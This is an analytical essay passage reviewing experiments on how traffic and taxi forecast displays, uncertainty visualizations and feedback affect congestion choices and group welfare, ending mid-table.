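Lu reports that the recommendations backfired, lowering the group's average payoff from 92.8 points to 87.3, while the tax raised it from 93.0 to 95.7. These payoffs don't fit Lu's figures for how many people chose B, which imply that both interventions raised the average payoff by about 5 points. In bad rounds, the recommendations did push too many people into B, but the tax left too few there. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that tailored information does harm.

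It is better evidence that people don't follow such advice closely enough for it to work as designed. Participants followed about 75% of recommendations. Lu suggests that those who chose B after being told to choose A were gambling that the others would obey and leave B uncrowded. Given what the others actually did, though, choosing B after being told to choose A earned about 18 points on average, compared with 22.5 for choosing A. Most of the shortfall from the best possible payoff came from good rounds, when everyone was told to choose A and about a quarter chose B anyway.

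A larger experiment also found that people did not follow recommendations often enough. In *For the 'Greater Good'*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) divided 2,600 people into groups of four, and each group shared two options with two places each. Participants were uncertain what one option was worth to them. Some received a recommendation designed to maximise the group's total payoff, while others learned exactly what both options would pay them.

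About 71.5% of people followed the recommendation, but the groups did no better than groups with full information, even when following it was in each person's own interest. When following it was not in their own interest, 38% still did, largely because they had misunderstood the game. A planner can hardly rely on this, since people may stop following the recommendation once they understand the game.

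### Honesty, fairness and trust

A company that withholds the highway report says nothing false, and Lu's planner told participants that the recommendations were meant to help the group earn more. Both are more honest than displaying a forecast the company knows to be wrong, like the 31% in the first section that got 44% of the crowd to choose A. But drivers who open a traffic app probably expect it to tell them what it knows about their road. On a bad day, half of them would spend 40 minutes on the highway while the company knew that the side road took 30.

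The best defence is that drivers might agree to this in advance. In Lu's game, each person can expect 22 points a round if everyone follows the recommendations, compared with 20 if everyone knows the conditions. But to agree, they would need to know the rule and share the bad luck. In a bad round, the people sent to B earn 20 points and the others earn 10. Lu's planner chose at random each time, so earnings would even out over many rounds, but they wouldn't if a navigation company always sent drivers from the same neighbourhood the slow way.

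Total welfare can hide this kind of unfairness. Suppose the company sells the highway report to a tenth of the drivers. At equilibrium, the buyers average 26.1 minutes and everyone else averages 30.4, but the overall average is still 30. (*Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) studies a planner whose signal reaches only some of the travellers.) The total also counts every minute equally, although ten minutes matter more to someone with a flight to catch.

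Withholding the report may not last either. A driver who is the only one to get the report saves 5 minutes, so a rival app has a good reason to publish it. Drivers would then have a reason to switch to that app, even though they would all be worse off once everyone had switched.

Drivers who learn that a company is steering them may also stop following its advice. Dasgupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Andreas Ziegler in which people followed private signals less often than public ones, partly because they disliked complexity and being treated differently from others. In Lu's experiment, the number of people at B in bad rounds rose by about 0.1 per round while the recommendations were in use. People may have been losing faith in the advice, but the evidence is weak because there were only three sessions.

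A city that judges displays by the group's outcome doesn't have to hide anything if it can charge for the road. In the highway example, it could publish the report and set a toll worth 10 minutes of a driver's time on good days. Half of the drivers would then stay on the side road, and the average journey on those days would fall from 30 minutes to 25. But drivers would gain only if the city returned the money to them, because the toll costs those on the highway as much as the time they save is worth.

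## Do people allow for others who see the same forecast?

The choice between showing uncertainty, a single number or past errors depends partly on whether people consider that others see the same forecast. If drivers ignore one another, a display affects them as it would someone deciding alone, so the results from bus passengers apply. The main argument for a single number then fails, because making other people easier to predict doesn't help drivers who aren't trying to predict them. A record of past errors becomes more valuable, since it can correct for how drivers react to the forecast, which they haven't considered themselves. If drivers do allow for one another, they already make some of that correction, and how easily they can imagine what others will take from the display also matters.

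Researchers can measure this by showing people the same forecast twice and changing only whether others can see it. Kayongo and colleagues did this with the two-location game from the first section, in which A pays more than B only while less than 22% of the crowd is at A.

### Seen by one person or by everybody

Kayongo and colleagues recruited 606 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 400 who passed their attention checks. Each participant chose between A and B 20 times, in two blocks of ten. In the private block, the researchers told participants that nobody else could see the display. Participants' earnings would depend on earlier players who had chosen without a display, and the display showed a representative sample of those players. In the public block, everyone they were playing against could see the display too.

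Each block began with one choice made without a display. Nine displays followed in random order, each showing the choices of 30 earlier players. The share who chose A ranged from 10% to 50% in steps of 5 points, so A looked better in three displays and B in six. Some participants saw still bars, while others saw an animated HOP with 30 choices in each frame. All of them had the payoff rules and a table that converted shares into points. They did not learn the outcome of one choice before making the next, so the experiment measures first reactions.

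In the private block, the best choice was always the location that the display showed as better. Yet 25% to 40% of participants, depending on the share displayed, chose the other one. Kayongo and colleagues suggest that some were gambling, and that others took the conversion table to mean that every share was equally likely. If every share were equally likely, B would always look better, because it would average 50 points and A would average 25. Consistent with this explanation, participants were more likely to follow the display when it favoured B.

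Their estimates of the chance that A would pay more were also much too close to 50%. For example, when the display showed 10% at A, the true chance was about 97%. Their estimates were most accurate when the display showed 25%, but even then they were off by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

Many people went against a display that only they could see, so going against a public one doesn't by itself show that someone was thinking about the others. The evidence that people were doing so is the difference between the two blocks.

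### Two-thirds of the odds

Public access multiplied the odds that a participant would follow the display by 0.67. Kayongo and colleagues write that people were only about two-thirds as likely to follow it, which overstates the effect. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In their statistical model, a participant who saw still bars favouring A in the private block had about a 60% chance of choosing A, so the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.67 gives odds of about 1, which is a 50% chance. If people had been two-thirds as likely to follow the display, the chance would have been 40%.

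The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out that an odds ratio always makes an effect look larger than the ratio of the two chances does. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) give the example of a drug with which 85% of patients survive, compared with 70% on a placebo. The odds of survival are 2.4 times as high with the drug, but the chance of survival is only 1.2 times as high. The difference between the two ratios is small for rare events and large for common ones, such as following a display.

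The table shows the chance that a typical participant follows the display, calculated from Kayongo and colleagues' estimates with the difference between the displayed payoffs held fixed.

| | Only the participant sees it | Everyone sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Still bars, A looks better | 60% | 50% |
| HOP, A looks better | 52% | 45% |
| Still bars, B looks better | 76% | 68% |
| HOP, B looks better | 70% | 63% |

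Public access lowered the chance by 6 to 10 percentage points. So people did allow for the others, but most would have made the same choice if nobody else had seen the display.

Some features of the experiment may have made this effect larger than it would be among app users. The attention checks removed people who couldn't say whether others had access to the display, and those people were the least likely to allow for it. Everyone who remained played both blocks, and the instructions between them pointed out exactly what had changed. The researchers also asked participants how likely their choice was to pay more. Camerer and colleagues note that players sometimes think further ahead when asked what they expect others to do, and this question may have had a similar effect.

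The small stakes, by contrast, may have led participants to think fewer steps ahead. Participants earned an average bonus of $1.57 for the whole experiment. In one guessing game, Camerer and colleagues estimated that players thought about twice as many steps ahead when the stakes were $4 as when they were $1.

### Still bars and moving bars

Kayongo and colleagues expected HOPs to make other people harder to predict, which is the third premise in the argument for a single number. HOPs made people less likely to follow the display (odds ratio 0.71). But that estimate comes from the private block, where people didn't have to predict how others would react to the display, so it mostly reflects how people read a moving chart.

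The researchers speculate that people felt more confident with still bars because the bars showed no uncertainty. The frames may also have misled people. When the underlying share was 20%, A was the better choice, but about four in ten frames would have shown seven or more of the 30 players at A, enough to make B look better. Someone who reacted to the last few frames could easily have picked B.

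If the premise is right, public access should have changed people's choices less when they saw HOPs than when they saw still bars. The estimated difference is in that direction, at 0.12 on the model's log-odds scale, but the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.33. The effect of public access with still bars was −0.41, so at the ends of the interval HOPs would either increase that effect by about a fifth or remove about four-fifths of it. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect the effect of public access, not this smaller difference. Jessica Hullman later wrote that the team had seen "only a little evidence" for the idea, and that the results were noisy, perhaps because people got no feedback or because the task felt too abstract.

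### What people said they were doing

The researchers also asked participants to describe their strategies, once without a display and once with one in each block. Of the 1,600 answers, 1,163 were usable. The table gives the results for the public block.

| Strategy described | No display | Still bars | HOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating how others would react to the display | – | 32% | 24% |
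| Anticipating how others would react to the payoffs | 28% | 1% | 2% |
| Choosing what the display showed as better | – | 42% | 53% |
| Going by the payoffs alone | 61% | 15% | 15% |
| Choosing at random | 11% | 9% | 6% |

A larger share of people who saw still bars described anticipating others than of people who saw HOPs, as we would expect from the argument for a single number. But the 8-point gap isn't strong evidence. If the usable answers were spread evenly, each percentage is based on about 145 people, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that size.

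People's answers also didn't match their choices well. Those who saw HOPs were more likely to say they chose whichever option the display showed as better, yet they were less likely to choose it. They may have been responding sincerely to frames that favored different options. The researchers asked only about the last display in each block, which may also explain some of the mismatch.

People who saw that crowding could lower an option's payoff sometimes chose it regardless. One participant who favoured B reported choosing it "anyway", despite writing that "everyone else knows this too" and that B would pay less if they all went there.

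If we count those who anticipated others as thinking two or more steps ahead, the cognitive hierarchy model produces that many of them when the average is about one step. This is lower than the usual 1.5 but higher than the 0.73 that Camerer and colleagues found for the market entry game. This estimate is rough because Kayongo and colleagues didn't measure anyone's level of reasoning.

### Why showing the equilibrium didn't produce it

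In this experiment, people didn't play the Nash equilibrium when they saw a share close to it, though a company displaying it might hope they would. The equilibrium was 22%, and the nearest displayed shares were 20% and 25%. When people saw shares around that level, they split roughly evenly between A and B.

At the equilibrium, 22% of people choose A and 78% choose B, and both locations pay the same. Someone who believes a display showing this split therefore has no reason to prefer either location. If people then guess, about half will pick A, rather than 22%. The share at A came closest to 22% when the display showed 40% or 50%, which made A look too crowded.

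Kayongo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results from the public block to estimate the visualization equilibrium, the displayed share that matches what people then do. The estimate was 34% for still bars (95% interval 32% to 36%) and 35% for HOPs (33% to 37%), so the format made little difference to which forecast would come true. Such a forecast would be right only on average, because the share at A in groups of 30 would typically vary by about 9 percentage points either way.

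A correct forecast of 34% also shows people that they would earn more at B (40.4 points) than at A (29.8). It comes true because a third of the crowd goes to A anyway. If those people learned from experience to choose B, the forecast would become wrong, and the visualization equilibrium would move towards 22%. We therefore can't assume that a forecast that works for first-time users will keep working as they gain experience. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, too, information that hurt groups at first helped them later. Zhang and colleagues used repeated play in their taxi experiment partly for this reason.

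People would have gained most from allowing for the others when the display showed a low share at A. When it showed 15% or 20%, A looked slightly better, and about 44% of people went there. They earned about 27 points, while those who went to B earned about 46.

### Did the display make the group better off?

Kayongo and colleagues point out that the crowd earns more at the visualization equilibrium, with 34% at A, than at the Nash equilibrium. The average payoff is 36.8 points rather than 33.3, and the maximum is 37.8. They describe this behaviour as less selfish.

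But people would do better still, averaging 37.5 points, if they ignored the display and tossed a coin. In this game, any shift from the Nash equilibrium towards an even split raises welfare, whether people are being considerate, confused or careless.

Choices made without a display are a better comparison. In the public block, about as many people chose A without a display as when the display showed 30%, 35% or 45%. This suggests that roughly a third chose A without a display, which gives an average payoff of about 36.7 points, almost the same as at the visualization equilibrium. The cognitive hierarchy model also predicts that 36% choose A without a display, if people think 1.5 steps ahead on average. The higher payoff is therefore not evidence that the display helped.

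Displaying 15% or 20% may have helped, since the resulting share at A was close to the optimum of 44%. But the gain over tossing coins is only about 0.3 points, and the company would have to publish a forecast wrong by at least 24 percentage points.

Kayongo and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum in their game is closer to an even split than the Nash equilibrium is, and recommend trying other games. Suppose that A paid 90 − 80p points and B paid 60 + 20p, where p is again the share at A. At the Nash equilibrium, 30% of the crowd would go to A and everyone would earn 66 points. The optimum would be 25% at A, with an average of 66.25 points. If guesswork raised the share at A to 40%, the average would fall to 64 points, and an even split would lower it to 60. An experiment with payoffs like these could distinguish the effect of a helpful display from that of random choices.

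### Forty days on two roads

People might allow for one another more once they have seen the results of earlier choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 240 people play a congestion game for 40 rounds, in 12 groups of 20. Each of two identical roads took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so both took 60 minutes when drivers split evenly. Six groups saw both roads' travel times from the previous round. The other six saw a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, with a warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road. All players could also see their own recent travel times.

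The crowds didn't swing from one road to the other. The average journey took 62.0 minutes with the travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning. If people had chosen a road by tossing a coin, the average would also have been 62.0 minutes, so the averages alone can't show whether people were allowing for one another.

Individual choices were not random. Some people took the previously less crowded road in most rounds, and others usually avoided it. People who did either in the first half of the game tended to do the same in the second. The differences between people were about three times as large as random choices would produce. The two groups roughly balanced, and on average people took the previously less crowded road 51% of the time.

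Among people who saw travel times, 62 of 118 said they usually took the slower-looking road because they expected other drivers to switch, while 35 said they took the faster-looking one. Among the 119 people given the tip and warning, the numbers were 47 and 38. If people had consistently done what they said, those who saw travel times should have taken the less crowded road clearly less than half the time. People seem to say they anticipate others more often than they act on it, which is another reason to be careful with the strategies participants reported to Kayongo and colleagues.

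The warning explicitly mentioned what people are thought to overlook, but it had no detectable effect on how evenly groups used the roads. Perhaps most people who were going to think of this point had already done so. With only six groups for each message, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

If nearly everyone makes the same allowance for others, the result can be as bad as if nobody makes any. Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with groups of 50 AI agents, all using the same small OpenAI model. The average journey took 64 minutes with the tip alone and 95 minutes with the warning added, because about 96% of the agents then crowded onto one road and avoided the nearly empty one. Human groups may have avoided this crowding because their members reacted differently from one another.

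People also adjusted when the others behaved predictably. In groups of 5 people and 15 AI agents, where the agents almost always avoided the recommended road, people took it 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. Over the main part of the game, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. People don't seem to have needed an accurate picture of the group, since learning which road was usually faster would have been enough. On average, they guessed that 63% of the players were agents when 25% were, and 69% when 75% were.

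### When it pays to match the others

In a coordination game, allowing for others means relying more on shared information. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested this with 288 participants, mostly students, in Strasbourg. In each round, two players tried to guess an unknown number. Each had a private clue, and both saw a shared one. All clues were equally reliable and within 10 of the number. In one version, players lost points both for missing the number and for differing from their partner's guess, with equal weight on each.

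Suppose the shared clue is 200 and your private clue is 190.

- If you ignore your partner, you should guess 195, halfway between the clues.
- If you remember that your partner also sees 200, but assume that they guess halfway between their own two clues, you should guess 196.25.
- If you both allow for each other fully, as at the Nash equilibrium, you should guess about 196.7.

On average, players gave more weight to the shared clue than to the private one, but less than they would at equilibrium. Their choices were closer to those of someone who allows for their partner seeing the shared clue but forgets that the partner does the same. In another version, players only had to match each other, and could have done so perfectly by both naming the shared clue. They still gave some weight to their private clues, so their guesses often differed.

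Players' stated beliefs partly explain this. They underestimated how much the shared clue revealed about their partner's beliefs. But even allowing for that mistake, they relied on the clue less than equilibrium would require.

Allowing only partly for others can protect a group from a poor forecast. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, study a model in which each person gains by matching others, but the group gains only when people's choices are close to the truth. At equilibrium, people can rely so heavily on a public forecast that making it slightly more accurate leaves the group worse off. By the model's formula, this can happen only if the forecast's precision (one divided by the variance of its errors) is less than an eighth of that of people's private information. If people reason as most players did in the experiment,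 a more accurate forecast always helps the group. The harm appears only when they think at least one step further and rely on the forecast more because they expect others to do so too.

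## Do uncertainty and feedback displays improve choices against others?

People who only partly account for others' choices might choose better if the display showed more information. In a taxi experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested showing participants how uncertain the forecast was and, afterwards, how far it had missed. Their participants played repeatedly in a realistic setting, whereas those in the two-location experiment by Kayongo and colleagues chose between abstract options and never learned the results. Full feedback made participants in the taxi experiment better at predicting other drivers. There was much weaker evidence that showing uncertainty made their choices worse, and neither addition clearly got them more passengers.

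### A taxi market made from trip records

The researchers used records of 2.1 million taxi trips in Chicago. They picked three busy neighbouring districts, which they called West, North and East, and weekdays without unusual weather or large events. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose where to look for a passenger at 9 a.m. on one of those days.

Trip records show where drivers found passengers, but not where they looked and found nobody. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated where drivers searched, using each driver's habits over the previous ten days. For example, if a driver had dropped passengers off at a certain place and then found the next passenger in West three times and in North once, a simulation would send that driver to West with a 75% chance. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each round to get a range of ways drivers might be spread across the districts. A statistical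 model fitted to data from 221 weekdays then estimated the chance of a pickup in each district from the number of drivers there.

Some participants saw a static network diagram showing the average of the 1,000 simulations. The chance of a pickup was written above each district, and thicker lines led to the districts that would attract more drivers. Others saw a HOP version of the diagram, which switched to a different simulation every fifth of a second.

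In each round, all participants guessed how many of the other drivers would go to each district. They then got either choice-only feedback or full feedback, which showed the forecast, the outcome and their own guess side by side. Participants earned $2 for taking part and 20 cents for each pickup.

### Telling people how the others think

Zhang and colleagues assigned people to different levels of reasoning so they could compare them. The level-0 drivers were the real drivers in the trip records, who had never seen the display. Level-1 participants read that all other drivers would ignore the display. Level-2 participants read that 40% of the others would ignore it and 60% would consult it in the false belief that nobody else did.

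A level-1 participant therefore only had to pick the district with the highest displayed chance, while a level-2 participant had to consider that most other drivers would pick it too.

The experiment ran in stages because each level's results depended on the levels below. Level-1 participants played first, and the researchers scored them against the drivers in the trip records. Level-2 participants then played the same rounds in the same order against a mix of those drivers and the level-1 participants, who had already made their choices.

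Finally, the researchers combined the choices of all three levels to calculate welfare and forecast shift for the whole population of drivers, a combined outcome that no participant saw. They used 30% level 0, 40% level 1 and 30% level 2, roughly the proportions the cognitive hierarchy model predicts for an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning if nobody goes beyond level 2.

The main experiment had a target of 840 people, 480 at level 1 and 360 at level 2, and produced 841 usable responses. In one of two replications, 421 new people played the same rounds in a different order. In the other, 311 new level-2 participants read that 80% of the other drivers would follow the display, and level 2 made up half of the combined population.

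### What the displays changed

The table shows estimates from the main experiment, with 95% intervals in brackets. The best response is the district with the highest chance of a pickup if the participant's assigned belief is correct. Each column combines both versions of the other factor, so the static column includes participants with either kind of feedback.

| | Static | Animated | Choice-only feedback | Full feedback |
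|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: best responses | 84% (71–93) | 80% (66–91) | 83% (70–93) | 80% (67–92) |
| Level 2: best responses | 61% (25–91) | 40% (18–80) | 40% (19–85) | 59% (26–90) |
| Level 2: error in guessing where others would go | No clear difference | No clear difference | 27.3 (23.8–32.2) | 19.0 (16.9–21.0) |
| Forecast shift | 4.4 (2.5–8.1) | 4.7 (2.5–14.1) | 5.7 (2.6–14.1) | 3.9 (2.4–6.3) |

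The last two rows show the average distance drivers would have to move across a grid to turn one split into the other. The units mean little on their own, but lower numbers are better.

At level 2, the gaps are 21 points between displays and 19 points between kinds of feedback, with very wide intervals that mostly overlap. Part of their width comes from changes over the 15 rounds, so the overlap doesn't show that the displays made no difference. But Zhang and colleagues give no interval for the difference itself, and they call their evidence against showing uncertainty weak. Both replications found gaps in the same direction, again with overlapping intervals.

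The clearest result is that full feedback helped level-2 participants guess where others would go. Their errors were about 30% smaller than with choice-only feedback, and the intervals for the two types of feedback don't overlap. Full feedback also had an advantage in both replications.

Participants guessed what others would do about equally well with static and animated displays. This does not support the argument that a single number makes other people easier to predict, or Zhang and colleagues' recommendation of static displays for helping people anticipate others. If level-2 participants did choose better with the static display, the reason was probably something other than easier prediction, such as how easily they could read the chances of a pickup.

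Better choices brought few extra passengers. Level-2 participants found passengers more often than level-1 participants in the combined outcome. Across all three experiments, full feedback raised the level-2 pickup rate by 3.4 percentage points (interval −3 to 10.4), or about one extra passenger every 30 rounds. The static display raised it by 0.8 points (interval −6.9 to 8.6). One reason for the small gains is that the best-response scores leave out the other level-2 drivers, who were heading for the same district.

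### East was always the right answer

According to an appendix to the paper, the best response at level 2 was East in all 15 rounds, although North was equally good in two of them for people with the static display. At level 1, West was best, or tied for best, in 13 rounds.

A level-2 participant could therefore get a perfect score by choosing East every time without looking at the forecast. Full feedback made this easier to discover because it showed the outcome in every district. The replication changed the order of the rounds, but it doesn't rule out this explanation because it used the same days, so East was still always best.

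The display also lacked information that level-2 participants needed. It showed the chance of a pickup for the expected number of drivers, but not how quickly that chance would change as a district filled up or emptied. Someone who correctly avoided West still had to choose between East and North, and a random choice would have been right about half the time. Full feedback may have helped mainly by showing which of the two was better.

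Real drivers could benefit from the same lesson, since some districts may regularly turn out better than the forecast suggests. But we can't tell from the experiment whether people learned to correct a forecast from its past errors or just learned to go to East. Their more accurate guesses don't settle this, because people could have reused the split they saw after the previous round. In the replication, which used a different order of days, guesses became less accurate over the rounds, so the order seems to have mattered.

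### Second-guessing a sound forecast

Level-1 participants were playing against drivers who had never seen the forecast, so departing from it was a mistake. They did so in 16% to 20% of their choices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty and full feedback might have led some of them to second-guess the forecast.

This reading is based on differences of 4 percentage points between the displays and 3 between the kinds of feedback, with nearly identical intervals. A 4-point difference means that, over 15 rounds, participants departed from the forecast in an average of 0.6 more rounds. That is too small a difference to justify leaving out uncertainty or past errors.

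Level-1 participants' guesses about the other drivers also suggest that few were trying to outthink them. Their average errors were between 2.7 and 4.5, compared with 19 or more at level 2, so most seem to have accepted that the others would ignore the screen. Someone who left West because they expected a crowd there should have entered a high number for West. Those who left may instead have been gambling, misreading the display or trying somewhere new after failing to find a passenger.

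An average could hide a few people who did expect a crowd. Comparing each person's guess with their choice in the same round would show how common this was.

At level 2, going against the forecast was usually the right choice, but many participants didn't do it enough. In the combined outcome, more drivers went to West than the display had shown, and fewer went to North and East. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to level-2 participants who hadn't taken in their instructions. Of 83 informative comments from level-2 participants, 13 came from people who had reasoned like level 1 or guessed, so the instructions worked for about 84%.

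With so few comments, the share who misunderstood could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 25%. Commenting was optional, so the share could be higher among those who didn't comment. But misunderstanding can't explain most of the wrong choices, because only 40% of choices were best responses with choice-only feedback.

Because researchers assigned the levels, the experiment also doesn't show what people would do on their own. Real drivers don't get a message telling them that 60% of the others will follow the screen. They might not think about the others at all, or might have no idea how many will follow the forecast. The experiment shows how people use a belief they are given, which is easier than forming one.

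### What the animation left out

The animated display was a poor test of whether showing uncertainty helps. The displayed chances of a pickup changed five times a second, while people with the static display could read the exact figures at their own pace. A quantile dotplot or a simple range would have shown the uncertainty without moving. So we can't tell whether people had trouble with uncertainty or with a moving diagram, and the result provides little evidence about the still displays that worked well for bus passengers.

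The animation also showed the less important part of the uncertainty. The number of drivers in each district varied between frames only because the simulation made uninformed drivers' destinations partly random. With about 600 drivers choosing independently, the standard deviation of a district's share would be at most about 2 percentage points.

Drivers' reactions to the display could move the shares much further. Suppose a third of all drivers would go to West without a display, and level-1 drivers make up 40% of the population. If the forecast leads 82% of level-1 drivers to go to West, this alone raises West's share by almost 20 percentage points. A display that included these reactions might have helped level-2 participants more, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

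### How better choices can mean fewer pickups

Zhang and colleagues measured welfare by comparing total pickups in the combined outcome with the most that any split of drivers could have produced. They report that pickups reached 90% of this maximum with choice-only feedback (interval 86% to 94%) and 87% with full feedback (82% to 91%).

The paper doesn't state which experiment these figures describe. They are unlikely to come from the main experiment or the replication with a different order, because reported welfare in both was between 83% and 89% for every version of the display. They probably come from the replication with more level-2 drivers, where welfare was higher, or from all three experiments combined. In the main experiment, welfare rose slightly over the rounds with choice-only feedback and fell slightly with full feedback.

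Better individual choices can lower the total number of pickups if drivers gain by taking passengers from one another. In an invented example, East has 30 drivers and 30 passengers, while passengers in North are so spread out that each driver there has a 60% chance of finding one. If 10 drivers move from North to East, 40 drivers compete for 30 passengers, and each has a 75% chance. The drivers who moved are better off, but East still has 30 pickups and North has 6 fewer.

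Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result. Level-1 drivers crowd into West, and level-2 drivers who learn to avoid it crowd into East. North then offers a good chance of a pickup, but neither group notices.

Drivers' neglect of North explains why total pickups were below their maximum, but it doesn't fully explain why full feedback would lower the total. Full feedback mainly seems to have moved drivers from West to East, which lowers total pickups only if an extra driver adds fewer pickups in East than in West. In the researchers' model, pickups stop rising once a district has more drivers than it ever had in the trip records. If West had already passed that point, drivers could have left without reducing its pickups. The result may therefore depend on how the model treats driver numbers higher than any in the data.

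The estimates also suggest that level-0 drivers, who never saw the screen, might have lost out. Over all three experiments, full feedback raised pickup rates by 1.7 percentage points at level 1 and 3.4 points at level 2. Given these gains and the main experiment's mix of levels, total pickups could fall only if level-0 drivers became at least 5.7 points less likely to find a passenger. The intervals for both gains include zero, so this loss is only a possibility. But a company that surveyed only the drivers who used its display would miss it.

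The staged design may have caused the fall in welfare. Level-2 participants never saw how many others at their own level had gone to East, so full feedback kept showing East as the best choice even when it was crowded in the combined outcome. In a live game, they would have seen it fill up, and some would probably have tried North. The live groups in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* also did worse at first when everyone had full feedback, but they did better after more practice. Fifteen rounds may be too few to see such a recovery.

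### Would a smaller miss win more trust?

Full feedback had one apparent benefit for the company, a smaller forecast shift (3.9, compared with 5.7 for choice-only feedback). As more level-2 drivers chose East, the crowd in West shrank and the overall split moved closer to the forecast. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this would make drivers trust and rely on the display more.

The evidence for a lasting benefit is weak. The intervals overlap, and by the final round of the main experiment the forecast shift was about the same in all four versions. In the replication with more level-2 drivers, the shift grew over the rounds in every version except the static display with full feedback, so that combination may have had a more lasting advantage there.

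The claim about trust is even weaker, because the researchers measured neither trust nor reliance. Participants also could not have responded to the smaller forecast shift, since they never saw the combined outcome. With full feedback, level-1 participants saw a nearly correct forecast, while level-2 participants saw one that was often badly wrong. With choice-only feedback, no participants saw how far off the forecast was.

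This last difference would also apply to a taxi company that published its forecast errors. Its drivers would see every miss, whereas drivers who learn only whether they found a passenger may blame bad luck rather than the forecast. Publishing the errors could therefore reduce trust even if it made the forecast more accurate. It could also increase trust, because Zhang and colleagues may be right that drivers would value openness about errors.

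### Auctions and live groups

No independent team seems to have replicated the taxi experiment by December 2026. The closest follow-up, *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025), shares two authors with it. It tested displays in an auction where 704 people each tried to sell an item against a computer opponent. The seller with the lower bid won and received that bid. Each participant's item cost them 85 coins, so a higher bid meant more profit from a sale but a smaller chance of winning. For example, a bid of 100 that wins half the time earns 7.5 coins on average, while a bid of 90 that wins 80% of the time earns 4.

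Some participants saw the chance of winning with each bid. Others saw the average profit from each bid, shown as curves or a coloured grid, for sellers with several different costs. The profit displays led to significantly better bids, but even with the best display, participants made only about 64% of the maximum average profit. They usually bid too low. Some wrote that they had recognised the best bid but bid lower to make winning more likely.

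Everyone learned whether they had won and what they had earned. In half of the rounds, they also saw the item cost at which their bid would have been the best one. If this figure was below 85, they had bid too low. This extra feedback brought no significant improvement. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a 3% difference between displays, so the feedback probably had no large benefit.

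The computer's typical bids changed from round to round, so participants couldn't learn one bid that always worked. This may be why extra feedback helped less than in the taxi experiment, where East was always best. But the auction feedback was also harder to interpret and didn't show what other bids would have earned, which may also explain the difference.

A second auction experiment, with 240 people, suggests that uncertainty can affect choices even when people see the same kind of chart. One group practised in rounds where a bid earned exactly the profit shown on the chart. By the end of practice, they earned 71% of the maximum profit, but this fell to 60% when winning again depended on chance. Kayongo and colleagues think that people prefer a likely win to a higher average profit. A taxi driver may likewise want to avoid going home without a fare, and changing the forecast's format would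 not remove that preference.

The auction opponent in this follow-up was a computer that didn't react to participants or their displays, so the results can't show how people respond to one another. Ezaki and colleagues used live groups in their two-road game, but they compared travel times with a tip and a warning, neither of which showed uncertainty.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would put people in live groups where everyone's choices affect everyone's payoffs, and it may not need a huge sample. Ezaki and colleagues compared their two messages using 12 groups of 20, and estimated that the tip and warning brought the split 0.5 percentage points closer to even, with an interval from 1.6 points closer to 0.6 points further away. Results would probably vary more with three unequal districts, but dozens of groups might be enough to detect an effect that would matter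 to a taxi company.

The best district should change from round to round, so that participants have to use the forecast. After enough practice, the researchers could replace the districts. People who had only learned to go to East would then lose their advantage, but people who had learned how the crowd reacts to a forecast would keep some of theirs. The experiment should also last much longer than 15 rounds, so that any early loss from full feedback has time to reverse.

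To separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of animation, an experiment should show some groups a single number, others a still dotplot and others an animated HOP. Participants should also use each display in a private version, where they play against recorded choices by people who had no display. If animation is just harder to read, it should hurt choices about equally whether or not the other players see it. If animation makes other people harder to predict, it should hurt choices more when everyone sees it, and also make people's guesses about the others less accurate.

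Studies also need to test the parts of full feedback separately. Some groups could see how far off the forecast was, others what each district would have paid, and others both. This would show whether a record of forecast errors helps people who can't see what the other districts would have paid.

The researchers shouldn't assign beliefs, but they could first use a beauty contest game to measure how many steps ahead people think. That would show whether less strategic people do better when they aren't shown uncertainty or feedback. Zhang and colleagues also suggest asking people how much they would pay to use the display. Asking this before and after a series of forecast misses would test the claim about trust.

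A field test might also be possible. *Driver Guidance System (DGS) for Taxi Drivers*, a research project's web page, reports that a large natural experiment showed the value of information and guidance for drivers' productivity. A company testing a new display would need to alternate its whole fleet between the old and new displays, perhaps weekly, because if only half the drivers had the new one, they might find more passengers simply by taking them from the other half.

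## When does following a shared forecast count as over-reliance?

In the taxi experiment, many level-2 participants followed a forecast they had good reason to doubt, and some level-1 participants departed from one they had good reason to trust. Zhang and colleagues could tell these mistakes from sensible choices only because they had told participants how the other drivers would behave. Outside such an experiment, researchers need another way to decide when people rely on a forecast too much.

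Most definitions of over-reliance depend on whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which people over-rely only if they first decide correctly on their own and then switch to incorrect advice. This definition leaves out people whose first decision matched the advice, because researchers can't tell whether they relied on it or simply agreed.

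Both versions suit a medical diagnosis, whose accuracy doesn't depend on what people do with it. But a shared forecast can be right if few people follow it and wrong if many do.

### When followers make the forecast wrong

Suppose the screen in the two-location game shows 10% at A, so that A seems to pay 37 points and B 26. Call the share of the crowd who follow the screen f. They all go to A, while the rest split as the screen shows, with a tenth of them at A. The total share at A is then

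p = f + 0.1 × (1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.9f.

A pays more than B only while p is below 2/9, so f has to stay below about 14%.

| Share who follow the screen | Share at A | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
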